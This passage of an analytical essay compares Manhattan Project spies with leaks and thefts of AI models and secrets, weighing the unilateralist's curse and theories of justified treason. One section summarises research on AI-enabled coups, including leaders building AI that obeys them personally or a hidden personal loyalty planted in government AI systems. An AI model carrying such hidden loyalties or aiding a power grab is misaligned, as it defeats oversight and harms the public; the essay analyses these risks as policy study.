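Los Alamos eventually employed several thousand people, and any of them who understood enough about the bomb could have passed that knowledge to Moscow without asking anyone. Someone who was wrong about the first three premises could have felt as certain as someone who was right.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any one of several people can take a step alone. They all want the common good, but each separately and imperfectly estimates how much good the step would do. If the step would do harm, most of them will probably hold back. But one person who overestimates its value badly enough will take it anyway, and this is more likely the more people there are. Bostrom and colleagues call this the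 unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. As Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price. Schubert (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists leaks about weapons technology among the main examples of the curse.

Suppose that a leak would be wrong, and that each of *N* insiders has a probability *p* of mistakenly judging it right and going through with it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one leak is

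1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Number of insiders | Chance of a leak if *p* is 1% | Chance of a leak if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

At least four people at Los Alamos spied for Moscow, which is roughly one in a thousand, so even the right-hand column is not far-fetched. (Whether all four were mistaken is another matter.)

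A figure of 1 per cent applies only if the leak is clearly a bad idea. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, people's estimates of the leak's value follow a bell curve centred on the true value. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each person has a 16 per cent chance of thinking it positive. With only four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent.

The formula exaggerates the risk if people tend to make the same mistakes. If 300 insiders form 50 groups of six friends, and the friends in each group always agree, there are only 50 independent judgements. At a *p* of 1 per cent, the chance of a leak then falls from 95 to 39 per cent. If all 300 always agreed, the chance would be 1 per cent, but a mistake would produce 300 leakers. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges in a note that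 real people's information is not independent, but does not work out the consequences.

The atomic spies' judgements were probably far from independent. David Greenglass testified that he had thought two great powers with the bomb would "offset each other", which is nearly Hall's argument. He did not know that Hall was spying, but like Hall he admired the Soviet Union, and he believed its leaders were geniuses. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they were right if it came from a shared faith in the Soviet Union.

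### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the curse. People can pool what they know before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can ask how good the step would look if everyone else had judged it harmful, and act only if it still looks worthwhile. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

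People can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the law, a majority vote or even the tallest person in the group. Letting the tallest person decide does well in the model because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else.

Hall could not discuss a leak openly at Los Alamos without risking arrest. He did talk to his friend Saville Sax, but a friend with the same politics was likely to make the same mistakes. He could still have imagined a vote among his fellow scientists, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend for people who cannot communicate.

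The result of a vote among the scientists would have depended on the question. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an FBI account in which a Los Alamos scientist called Fuchs perhaps the only one there who acted on a theory "accepted by almost all of them". The physicist Martin Deutsch explained four decades later that most people had thought the Russians should be told that the bomb existed. The American government could have told them that openly, whereas Hall and Fuchs secretly handed over the design. Deutsch's recollection does not suggest that a majority would have voted to do the same.

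History seems to be evidence against deferring to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit that a lot of progress came from people whose contemporaries opposed them. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study presumably thought nobody should publish it.

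Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They add that Ellsberg might have won an imaginary vote that included people outside the government. This reply gives a leaker too much freedom to choose the voters. Hall could have imagined a vote of American citizens, who would probably have rejected the leak, or a vote of everyone the bomb might threaten, including Soviet citizens, which might well have approved it.

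*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another online essay, makes the narrower point that the curse is not a collective-action problem for every kind of agent, because someone who allows for it can largely escape it. But to do so they usually need to know roughly how many other people are in the same position, and Hall did not even know about Fuchs.

### The builders of a monopoly

The curse also applies to building a weapon. If five governments or companies could each build a dangerous technology, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to build it, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. The builder is then likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, which is a reason to distrust its assurances about its own monopoly.

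Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He meant to tell nobody, but when the war began he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. According to the paper, this set off the British bomb project. That probably gives him too much credit, since other physicists were making similar discoveries, but it fits the paper's general point that only one of those physicists had to decide to speak.

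The German physicist Werner Heisenberg said in the 1950s that in the summer of 1939 twelve people could still have prevented the bomb by agreeing not to build it. Such an agreement fails as soon as one of the twelve changes his mind.

Deference to a group can also make a monopoly stronger. Bostrom and colleagues' 2013 paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. If each boss deferred to the others, the cartel would last longer, and everyone else would be worse off. A leaker could argue that scientists likewise strengthen a dangerous government's monopoly when they keep its secrets out of respect for their colleagues' opinion.

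This is a good reply to anyone who thinks insiders should always conform. It does not show that a leak is the right response, because the leaker's estimate is just as open to error as the builder's.

### When treason is justified

According to All Souls College's summary, the philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that people may sometimes betray their own government, and occasionally must, to prevent serious violations of fundamental rights. She begins with a presumption against treason. Someone who gives secrets to a foreign state usually betrays fellow citizens' trust, breaks a promise to keep the secrets, and undermines institutions he benefits from. He therefore has to justify himself, and an official needs a stronger justification than an ordinary citizen.

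The presumption can be overcome because nobody can validly promise to help violate other people's basic rights. If a state is committing or planning such violations, and its secrets would help another state stop them, a citizen may give that state the secrets. He needs good evidence that his own side is in the wrong and that the recipient will use the secrets justly, and he must look for the evidence a reasonable person would look for. He must also consider how the leak may affect other people, including his own family.

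Fabre contrasts two Cold War spies. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who worked for Britain, had good reason to expect a broadly democratic government to use his information properly. Kim Philby, who worked for Moscow, had no comparable evidence about the Soviet authorities.

The legal scholar Youngjae Lee takes a stricter view in *Punishing Disloyalty* (2012). He rejects the usual arguments for a duty of loyalty to one's country, but still objects to people who undermine its means of defence. In his view, they act like vigilantes because they take over decisions about force that belong to the state. Fabre answers that this would also condemn the British and French volunteers who fought in the Spanish Civil War. That answer works better for the volunteers than for Hall, because a volunteer adds one soldier to a foreign war, while Hall was trying to change which governments would have atomic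 bombs.

Another objection is that citizens should accept some unjust decisions if a fair democratic procedure produced them. Fabre replies that governments seldom make foreign policy through such a procedure. This helps Hall's case a little, since American voters in 1944 had never heard of the Manhattan Project and had not chosen to have an atomic monopoly, although they had not chosen to give Stalin the bomb either.

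### Did Hall and Fuchs meet the conditions?

Hall and Fuchs both owed the kind of loyalty Fabre describes. Hall was an American citizen. Fuchs was a refugee whom Britain interned in 1940 but then gave a home and a career, and Fabre includes long-term residents who enjoy a society's benefits among those who owe it loyalty.

Neither man knew of a serious violation that his leak would stop. Hall feared what a future American government might do, and he later admitted that the danger had been unlikely. Fabre would allow a leak against a planned crime, but only with good evidence of the plan.

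Fuchs began spying in 1941, when Germany was the likely target of a British bomb. His belief that the West wanted Germany and Russia to destroy each other had some basis. Two days after Germany attacked Russia, Harry Truman, then a senator, said the United States should help whichever side was losing, so that the two would kill as many of each other as possible. But Truman did not make American policy in 1941, let alone British policy, and Britain became Russia's ally within weeks of the attack.

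Several spies thought the alliance with Moscow was a reason to share secrets. In Fabre's theory, the alliance makes treason harder to justify, because a citizen has less reason to expect his country to attack an ally than an enemy.

Both men fail most clearly on the choice of recipient. By 1944 Stalin had held his show trials, made a pact with Hitler and annexed the Baltic states. Newspapers had reported all of this, and Fuchs had found the pact hard to understand. Hall was only nineteen and may have known less, which partly excuses him, but he still falls short of Fabre's standard because he could have found out a good deal before he trusted Stalin with the bomb.

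A leaker also owes something to the people whom the recipient could harm. For Fabre, everyone has the same basic rights wherever they live, so Soviet citizens and their neighbours count as much as Americans. The physicist Peter Kapitsa lost all his posts and spent seven years under house arrest after he criticised Beria's management of the Soviet bomb project and asked to leave it. Less famous physicists who refused to work on the bomb apparently went to labour camps.

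Hall could have replied that an American nuclear attack would have killed far more Soviet citizens than Stalin's police would. That would have been a reasonable argument, but the Soviet bomb protected the police as well as the public. Hall did not have to weigh protecting the public against protecting the police in 1944 because he trusted the Soviet government.

Leakers have duties to their colleagues too. The scientists at Los Alamos who talked to Hall and Fuchs about their work assumed that neither would pass it to another government. Fabre thinks that someone who betrays a confidence owes an explanation, and perhaps an apology, even if the betrayal does good. Jeremy Stone, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in 1994, asked any surviving spies for a public explanation, or at least a sealed account left with their wills. Hall gave his explanation in 1997, but only after the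 United States had published the decrypts that named him.

Fabre also thinks that treason can be a duty, though not if the traitor runs a high risk of execution or a long prison sentence. Hall ran that risk, so even if he had met her other conditions, he would have been morally permitted, but not obliged, to leak information about the bomb.

### What other scientists tried

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr reached Los Alamos in 1943. He wanted the Western leaders to tell Moscow about the bomb before it was ready and seek an agreement to control it. He put his case to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, but he was notoriously hard to follow, and Churchill came away suspicious. That September the two leaders agreed to have Bohr investigated and to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

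Bohr kept trying, and on 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, he called for international control of atomic energy. He admitted that it could not work without open access to scientific information and international supervision, which Stalin was unlikely to allow. Half an hour into a later meeting, Dean Acheson told him that he had not yet understood a word Bohr had said.

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. At Los Alamos, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told him that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. *Rotblat Account* dates his "disagreeable shock" at this to March 1944. He recalls in *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed for a while in case the Germans found a shortcut to a bomb. Late that year he learned that they had given up long before, so he resigned and returned to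 England.

In *Retrospective*, Holdren describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His resignation did nothing to stop the bomb, partly because the authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They also had a thick file accusing him of spying, and his belongings vanished on the train journey out, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement. Hall, Fuchs and Greenglass were still working at Los Alamos when he left. Rotblat spent the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, and he and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

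Rotblat is the most awkward comparison for Hall. He had better evidence than Hall that Americans meant to use the bomb against Moscow, since he had heard it from Groves. He had the same chance to leak but left the project instead.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory used official channels. In June 1945 a committee under James Franck sent the government a report warning that a surprise attack with the bomb would set off an arms race. The Franck Report proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place instead. The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks later.

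Leo Szilard, another Chicago physicist, circulated a petition against using the bomb. Officials classified it as secret, then argued that it had to stay locked up because they had no troops to spare to guard it. At one stage they let no more than three people at a time discuss subjects such as international control at laboratory meetings.

After the war, the American government's Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* says Oppenheimer largely wrote the report, though he claimed to have written perhaps half. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American advantage. The article compares this reaction to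 China's recent response to calls for an AI slowdown.

Oppenheimer later said that nobody at the time could have been very confident of Soviet agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first real agreement on nuclear weapons in 1963, when they banned tests in the atmosphere.

### Can later failure excuse a leak in 1944?

None of these efforts prevented an arms race, but their failure could not have been Hall's reason for leaking. When he approached Soviet intelligence in October 1944, Rotblat had not yet resigned, the Franck Report was eight months away, and the Baruch plan did not exist. Bohr had already failed, but his dealings with Roosevelt and Churchill were secret.

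He might have said that their failure was easy to predict. If Roosevelt would not listen to the most respected physicist at Los Alamos, he was hardly going to listen to one of the youngest. This is a fair defence of someone who had considered the alternatives and given up on them. But Hall's accounts of his decision do not mention trying any, and he could have resigned, as Rotblat did. (An AI developer can make this defence harder to use by giving dissenters a real hearing.)

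Hall could also have waited. The Soviet laboratory that designed the bomb opened only in the spring of 1946, so the design would probably have lost little of its value if he had held it back until then. He could not have known this in 1944, but he did know that the war was still going on and that no country had a bomb yet, so the United States could not yet make any use of a monopoly.

Nunn May seems to have seen the connection between leaking and international control. He told investigators in 1946 that he had wanted to ensure that the development of atomic energy was not "confined to U.S.A.", and that he had stopped meeting Soviet agents partly because satisfactory international control now seemed possible. His other statements suggest less worry about a monopoly. But he had already handed over everything he could, so he gave up little by stopping.

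The leaks may even have helped the alternatives to fail. By 1946 Stalin had the design of a working bomb, so he had less reason to accept inspectors in exchange for a share in an international authority. The British arrested Nunn May in March 1946, the same month as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, when the American government needed its public to trust Moscow. The plan would probably have failed anyway, given Stalin's secrecy. If so, the leaks did less harm than they might have, but this does not make Hall's decision any better, because he took the risk without knowing how much could be lost.

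### Stone's "arrogators"

Stone called scientists who took such decisions on themselves "arrogators", meaning people who claim a right that is not theirs. His "arrogators of the left" were the atomic spies, who broke their promises of secrecy, and his "arrogator of the right" was Edward Teller, who in Stone's view exaggerated and manoeuvred until the United States built the hydrogen bomb. In 1946, for example, Teller wrote such an optimistic report on the bomb that a colleague made him tone it down. Three months later, the colleague learned from a librarian that Teller had restored the original version.

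The comparison is useful because it applies the same standard to people who spread a weapon and people who push for a new one. But it is too hard on Teller in one respect. He had to persuade the government, and Truman made the final decision, whereas Hall and Fuchs gave nobody the chance to refuse.

Stone was not sure what to make of the spies. He thought they had done little to change the risk of an American attack, because the United States was not inclined to attack. He also noted that by the 1960s American defence secretaries had come to want a balance of power, which "may, in part, vindicate" the spies. But this supports their opinion that a balance was desirable more than their decision to impose one. Even Groves, who had spent the war trying to keep the bomb from Moscow, wrote in 1961 that the danger of one-sided atomic war would pass only when each of the great powers had a full arsenal.

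Stone also asked whether Bohr had favoured proliferation. In November 1945 Soviet intelligence sent a physicist, Yakov Terletsky, to question Bohr about the bomb. Terletsky later recalled Bohr saying that "all the countries should have nuclear bombs and next Russia", because then nobody would dare to use them. Bohr seems to have told Oppenheimer in 1943 that the bomb would completely change warfare and make wars impossible to win. Stone concluded that Bohr had anticipated Kenneth Waltz, and that similar reasoning might be the only plausible motive for spies who were not communists.

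Terletsky recalled this conversation decades later, and Bohr had publicly called for international control only three months before it took place. Bohr may have thought the spread of the bomb was better than an American monopoly but worse than an agreement. He still gave Terletsky nothing secret. According to the report Beria sent to Stalin, Terletsky asked 22 questions, and Bohr's answers added almost nothing to the published Smyth Report. Bohr may have agreed with Hall about the balance of power, but he did not think this entitled him to give away secrets about the bomb.

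## AI models that have leaked, and why

The best-known leak of an AI model is that of LLaMA, a set of language models from Meta. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering the weights to approved researchers, someone posted them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Commentators soon argued that the spread of such models would take power away from a few large companies, which is close to Theodore Hall's reason for leaking atomic bomb secrets, but there is very little evidence that the leaker had this aim. The other well-known cases look even less like Hall's.

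### LLaMA

Meta said it was sharing LLaMA so that researchers could work on known faults of language models, such as bias and false statements. On 24 February 2023 it invited applications from researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. They had to accept a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

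The person who posted the weights used the name "llamanon". Since Meta had just sent copies to people outside the company, the most likely leaker is one of those people, or someone who got the files from one of them. An approved recipient counts as an insider. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* claimed that the leaker had carelessly left a personal identifier in the files, which would support this explanation. But the article gave no source for the claim and added that Meta did not seem to have acted on it.

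The evidence of motive is thin. Llamanon posted in a discussion where people tried out chatbots for role-playing. Someone then proposed adding the download link to Meta's own web page for the model, beside the application form, supposedly to "save bandwidth". The magazine took this as a dig at having to apply. The joke suggests impatience with Meta's control over access, but it may not have come from the leaker. People on 4chan wanted to use the model, and that alone could explain the leak.

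Meta was also an odd target for anyone worried about a monopoly. LLaMA was a strong model for its time. On a set of twenty tests it did better than OpenAI's older GPT-3 on every one, and better than Google's PaLM on all but two. But OpenAI and Google had large models of their own and kept the weights to themselves, whereas Meta was already sharing. An opponent of concentrated power would have had more reason to leak a model from OpenAI or Google. (The leaker may of course have had access only to Meta's.)

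### What followed the LLaMA leak

Users quickly copied LLaMA's weights to other sites. Meta sent takedown requests, which could remove particular copies but not the files people had already downloaded. Programmers then adapted the models to cheaper hardware. One ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip, and another ran a medium-sized version on a laptop. Many people who downloaded LLaMA therefore already had a machine that could run it.

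Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that supporters of open research hoped the leak would push developers to build better safeguards. Most large companies still kept their models closed. Meta said it would not give up open research, and in July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak may mainly have given the public this kind of model a few months early.

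In June, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to trace the copies (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They warned of fraud, malicious software and harassment. In one example they gave, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it.

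In their letter, the senators wrote more about what LLaMA could do than about what anyone had done with it. They mentioned automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, but otherwise relied mostly on abuses of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer had published openly, and of ChatGPT, which had not leaked. *Runaway LLaMA* describes one other case, a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. Its creator said he had downloaded his copy of LLaMA legitimately, so this case may not have resulted from the leak.

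The senators also doubted whether "leak" was the right word, and put it in quotation marks. They thought Meta should have known the weights would spread, and pointed out that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. If Meta had privately welcomed the spread, LLaMA would resemble the sales that Pakistan's government may have let A.Q. Khan make. But the takedown requests are evidence that Meta didn't welcome it, and if Meta had wanted everyone to have the weights, it could have published them openly, as it did with Llama 2. It seems more likely that Meta was careless or thought the risk acceptable, and being careless with the weights did not give anyone permission to share them.

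### The argument made afterwards

The closest thing to a balance-of-power argument came from two people with no known part in the leak. In *Open-Source LLMs*, a June 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo wrote that open models would "wrest power from the large tech corporations". They argued that hobbyists could now customise a model on a laptop in a few hours, and that spreading control among many developers would help prevent "undue influence" by a few. They accepted that nobody would be responsible for misuse, and that governments could no longer regulate the technology by regulating a handful of companies.

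The senators also granted in their letter that open models can help keep AI from being "dominated by a few select corporations". They disagreed with Schneier and Waldo mainly about whether the danger from misuse outweighed this benefit.

Schneier and Waldo probably credited LLaMA with too much. They listed Alpaca, Cerebras-GPT, Dolly, HuggingChat and StableLM as recent open models and said most were built on LLaMA, but Cerebras and Stability AI had trained theirs from scratch. Stanford researchers did build Alpaca on LLaMA, but they held back its weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. Researchers with Meta's permission to use LLaMA could have done this kind of work without the leak.

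The leak may not have given hobbyists much power, either. They could adapt LLaMA, but the ability to train a successor remained with a few companies, so the hobbyists had to wait for Meta or another rich developer to publish a better model of the same kind.

Schneier and Waldo mention a second leak that spring, in which a Google employee released an internal memo. In the memo, an engineer argued that the open-source community had overtaken the big companies. The memo only described the state of the competition, so this leak was not meant to prevent a monopoly.

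### Miqu, Stable Diffusion and NovelAI

In January 2024 a language model called Miqu appeared online. It came from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. If he was right, this was another case of an approved outsider sharing a model without permission. But Mensch was guessing at the employee's motive, and he had a reason to make the leak sound harmless. Still, preventing a monopoly seems an unlikely motive, because Mistral was a small challenger to the American companies.

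Two earlier leaks involved image generators. In August 2022, copies of Stable Diffusion that Stability AI had given to researchers leaked shortly before the company published the model. The leaker was probably an insider too, but could not have been breaking a monopoly that the company was about to give up. That October, NovelAI, which sold its own image generator, reported that someone had broken into its systems, and its software and models then circulated online. By the company's account, this was an outside hack rather than an insider's leak.

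### Linwei Ding

The case with the most evidence about motive concerns computer designs. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of trade secrets to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips and networking equipment in Google's data centres, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer for training and running AI models. The department did not list model weights among the categories of material he took.

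Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu. In 2023 he founded another Chinese company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions the company's experience with Google's platform and adds that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". That November he presented Zhisuan to investors at an investment firm's event in Beijing. The Wire China (2026), which followed his trial, describes this as the most important presentation of his life and says he dreamed of becoming a successful entrepreneur.

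A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence about what Ding knew or intended, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, telling him he "knew very well what he was doing". Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Mint reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, as $2,500.

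Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Ding did write one sentence that sounds like an argument from balance. In late 2023 he applied to a talent plan in Shanghai, a government scheme that rewards skilled people for working in China. He wrote that he would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Taken at face value, this means he wanted parity between China and the leading countries.

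But Ding wrote it to people who could give him money and status, so he had good reason to describe his company as serving China. He also wrote it months after he had finished the copying for which the jury convicted him. Chhabria noted the same gap when he acquitted Ding of espionage, finding that no rational jury could be sure that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The ruling leaves open whether Ding had that aim, since the prosecution had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

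Ding's conduct is better evidence of his motives than his application is. He built his plans around a start-up that he ran, which his lawyers say is now defunct. Someone who mainly wanted China to catch up could have given the designs to the Chinese companies best able to use them. Google also had no monopoly on such computers. Amazon and Microsoft design their own chips too, and Google designed its own partly to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, which sells such chips. Ambition explains nearly everything Ding did, though he may also have liked the idea of helping his country.

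### Abdulrahman Alfozan

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national who had worked at the company since July 2025. OpenAI's staff had found a hidden recording device in a conference room that executives used. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has not stood trial, and he denies taking secrets for Saudi Arabia.

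American officials immediately described the case as one of national security. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it showed why the United States had to win "the global super intelligence race" (Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026)). The formal charge was much narrower, and the complaint did not explain why Alfozan wanted the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026)).

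Prosecutors have since said that investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September 2026 that contained "what may be trade secrets". They also say he photographed a confidential document about a strategic partnership. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports both claims.

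The prosecutors' most suggestive evidence of motive is a series of messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family. The royal told Alfozan about a new Saudi AI initiative, asked him to join, and wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan seemed to agree. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*, the prosecutors do not say in their filing whether the royal asked him to record anything. Prosecutors also say the Saudi government had booked him and his family one-way flights to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest.

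Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. On 24 November he granted a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, because the prosecution had not shown that Alfozan was spying for Saudi Arabia. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

If the allegations about the recordings are true, he could have had several motives, including loyalty to Saudi Arabia and a wish to impress a future employer. Nothing that prosecutors have made public suggests that he objected to an American monopoly. The recordings may have contained mostly news about OpenAI's plans, although engineers can discuss technical secrets in a meeting. He had authorised access to OpenAI's offices and to some of its work, but the complaint says he had no authority to enter that room or attend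 meetings there. That would make him more like a burglar than like Hall, who passed on what he had learned in his own job.

### Leaks and thefts

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024. The two findings are compatible if theft means taking weights that the owner never handed over. Meta's and Mistral's models leaked after the companies gave the weights to outsiders and somebody broke the terms.

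NovelAI is harder to reconcile with the finding, because the company said an intruder got into its systems. The best explanation is probably that Bengio and colleagues were writing about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide variety of tasks, while NovelAI's model only generated images.

The finding is also limited to thefts that are "confirmed" and "publicly documented". A developer that discovers a theft may keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation, and one with poor security may never notice. A government that stole weights would have no reason to announce it. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how many thefts there have been. The Ding and Alfozan cases became known later or developed further in 2026, but they don't change the finding because neither man is accused of taking weights.

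### Do any of these cases fit the definition?

None of these cases clearly meets all four conditions for a balance-motivated leak.

| Case | Insider? | Unauthorised transfer? | Capability? | Aimed at a monopoly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Probably | Yes | Yes | Hardly possible, since publication was near |
| NovelAI, 2022 | No, by the company's account | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
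| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably | Yes | Yes | No good evidence |
| Miqu, 2024 | Yes, if Mistral is right | Yes | Yes | No good evidence |
| Ding, convicted 2026 | Yes | He copied secrets without permission; transfer unclear | Yes, designs for infrastructure | Probably not |
| Alfozan, charged 2026 | An employee, but not allowed in the room | Not established | Unclear | Unknown |

The entry for Ding's transfer is cautious because the Justice Department's account of the trial describes him copying files for himself and promising investors a computer based on them, but does not mention anyone else receiving the files.

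The LLaMA leak comes closest, and would qualify if llamanon turned out to be an approved researcher who wanted to stop a few companies from controlling AI. Even then, it would be a weak parallel to Hall's leak, because LLaMA gave nobody a decisive advantage over a rival state and several companies could already make similar models.

The AI cases probably look so different from the atomic ones mainly because no AI developer had a clear lead. Hall could expect one government to soon have a weapon that no other could match. Between 2022 and 2024, an insider at an AI company could see several competitors close behind or ahead, so a leak to prevent a monopoly would have had little point. The absence of such leaks in those years is poor evidence of how insiders would behave if one developer pulled far ahead.

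The known cases are also a biased sample, because everyone can see a public leak like LLaMA's, while a transfer to one rival government can stay secret for decades, as Hall's did. If someone in an AI laboratory has already done what Hall did, the public might not know.

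## What a leaked frontier model would do to the balance between powers

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. If an insider gave a frontier model's weights to a rival state with enough suitable computers, that state could soon match the developer's best model, but it would probably fall behind again within months. The value of this temporary parity depends on how dangerous an AI monopoly would be and what the rival could do with the model before it became outdated.

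### An AI monopoly compared with the atomic one

A power with a monopoly on very advanced AI might face none of the obstacles that limited the United States' nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, such as the shortage of bombs. It could run as many copies of the AI as its computers allowed, all from its own territory, and set them to planning, hacking or designing weapons. It could also use them on its own citizens.

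*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could help a small group seize power within its own country. Anyone attempting this today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and they may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, their refusal would matter much less. Leaders might build systems that obey them personally, or someone might hide a personal loyalty in systems that a government later relies on. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves, which would be a monopoly even if those people were a company's executives. The atomic bomb carried much less of this risk because it cannot do the work of running a city.

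Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, shares this fear. In a September 2026 interview, reported by Burg and Jekielek, he said that whoever controlled an army of superintelligent AIs "would be able to control the country, one way or another". He did not think a government takeover of the companies would solve this, because it would give the power to the president.

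The programmer who blogs as antirez doubts that governments are the main danger. He argues that no country that was first with a technology has ever tried to make its advantage permanent. That is too strong, since American officials in the 1960s at least considered attacking China's nuclear sites to keep it from getting the bomb. He has a better argument, which is that a government can do something terrible only if a lot of people agree to take part. But this is exactly the restraint that Davidson and his colleagues expect AI to remove, so it is reassuring only as long as AI cannot replace those people. (Antirez is himself worried about a few chief executives making decisions for everyone.)

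The first premise therefore looks stronger for advanced AI than it was for the bomb, if AI becomes as capable as these writers expect. But leaking a model to China would do little to stop an American president or company from using AI to take over the United States. It would also give the Chinese government a better tool for controlling its population, whereas the Soviet bomb protected Stalin's police but did not help them do their work.

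### A lead as time for safety

Kokotajlo fears concentrated power but does not want to spread the technology. He wants the leading American companies to have to slow down and put more of their resources into serving customers and doing medical research. He says this would allow time to find a better solution. It would also delay China, because American progress drives much of China's.

A leak would work against this plan. As the race models suggest, a developer with a short lead has more reason to cut corners. But a lead makes people safer only if the developer uses it for safety work, and some evidence suggests that companies do not feel free to do so. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories cited intense competitive pressure and asked the US government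 to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. An insider could take this as a sign that the front-runner would waste its lead, but it is equally good evidence that a closer rival would make things worse.

### How far behind the followers are

A leaked model can save a rival at most the time it would have needed to match the model on its own. The lag between open-weight models and the frontier gives a rough idea of how long that is, since any state can download open-weight models.

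Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so four months may be a low estimate.

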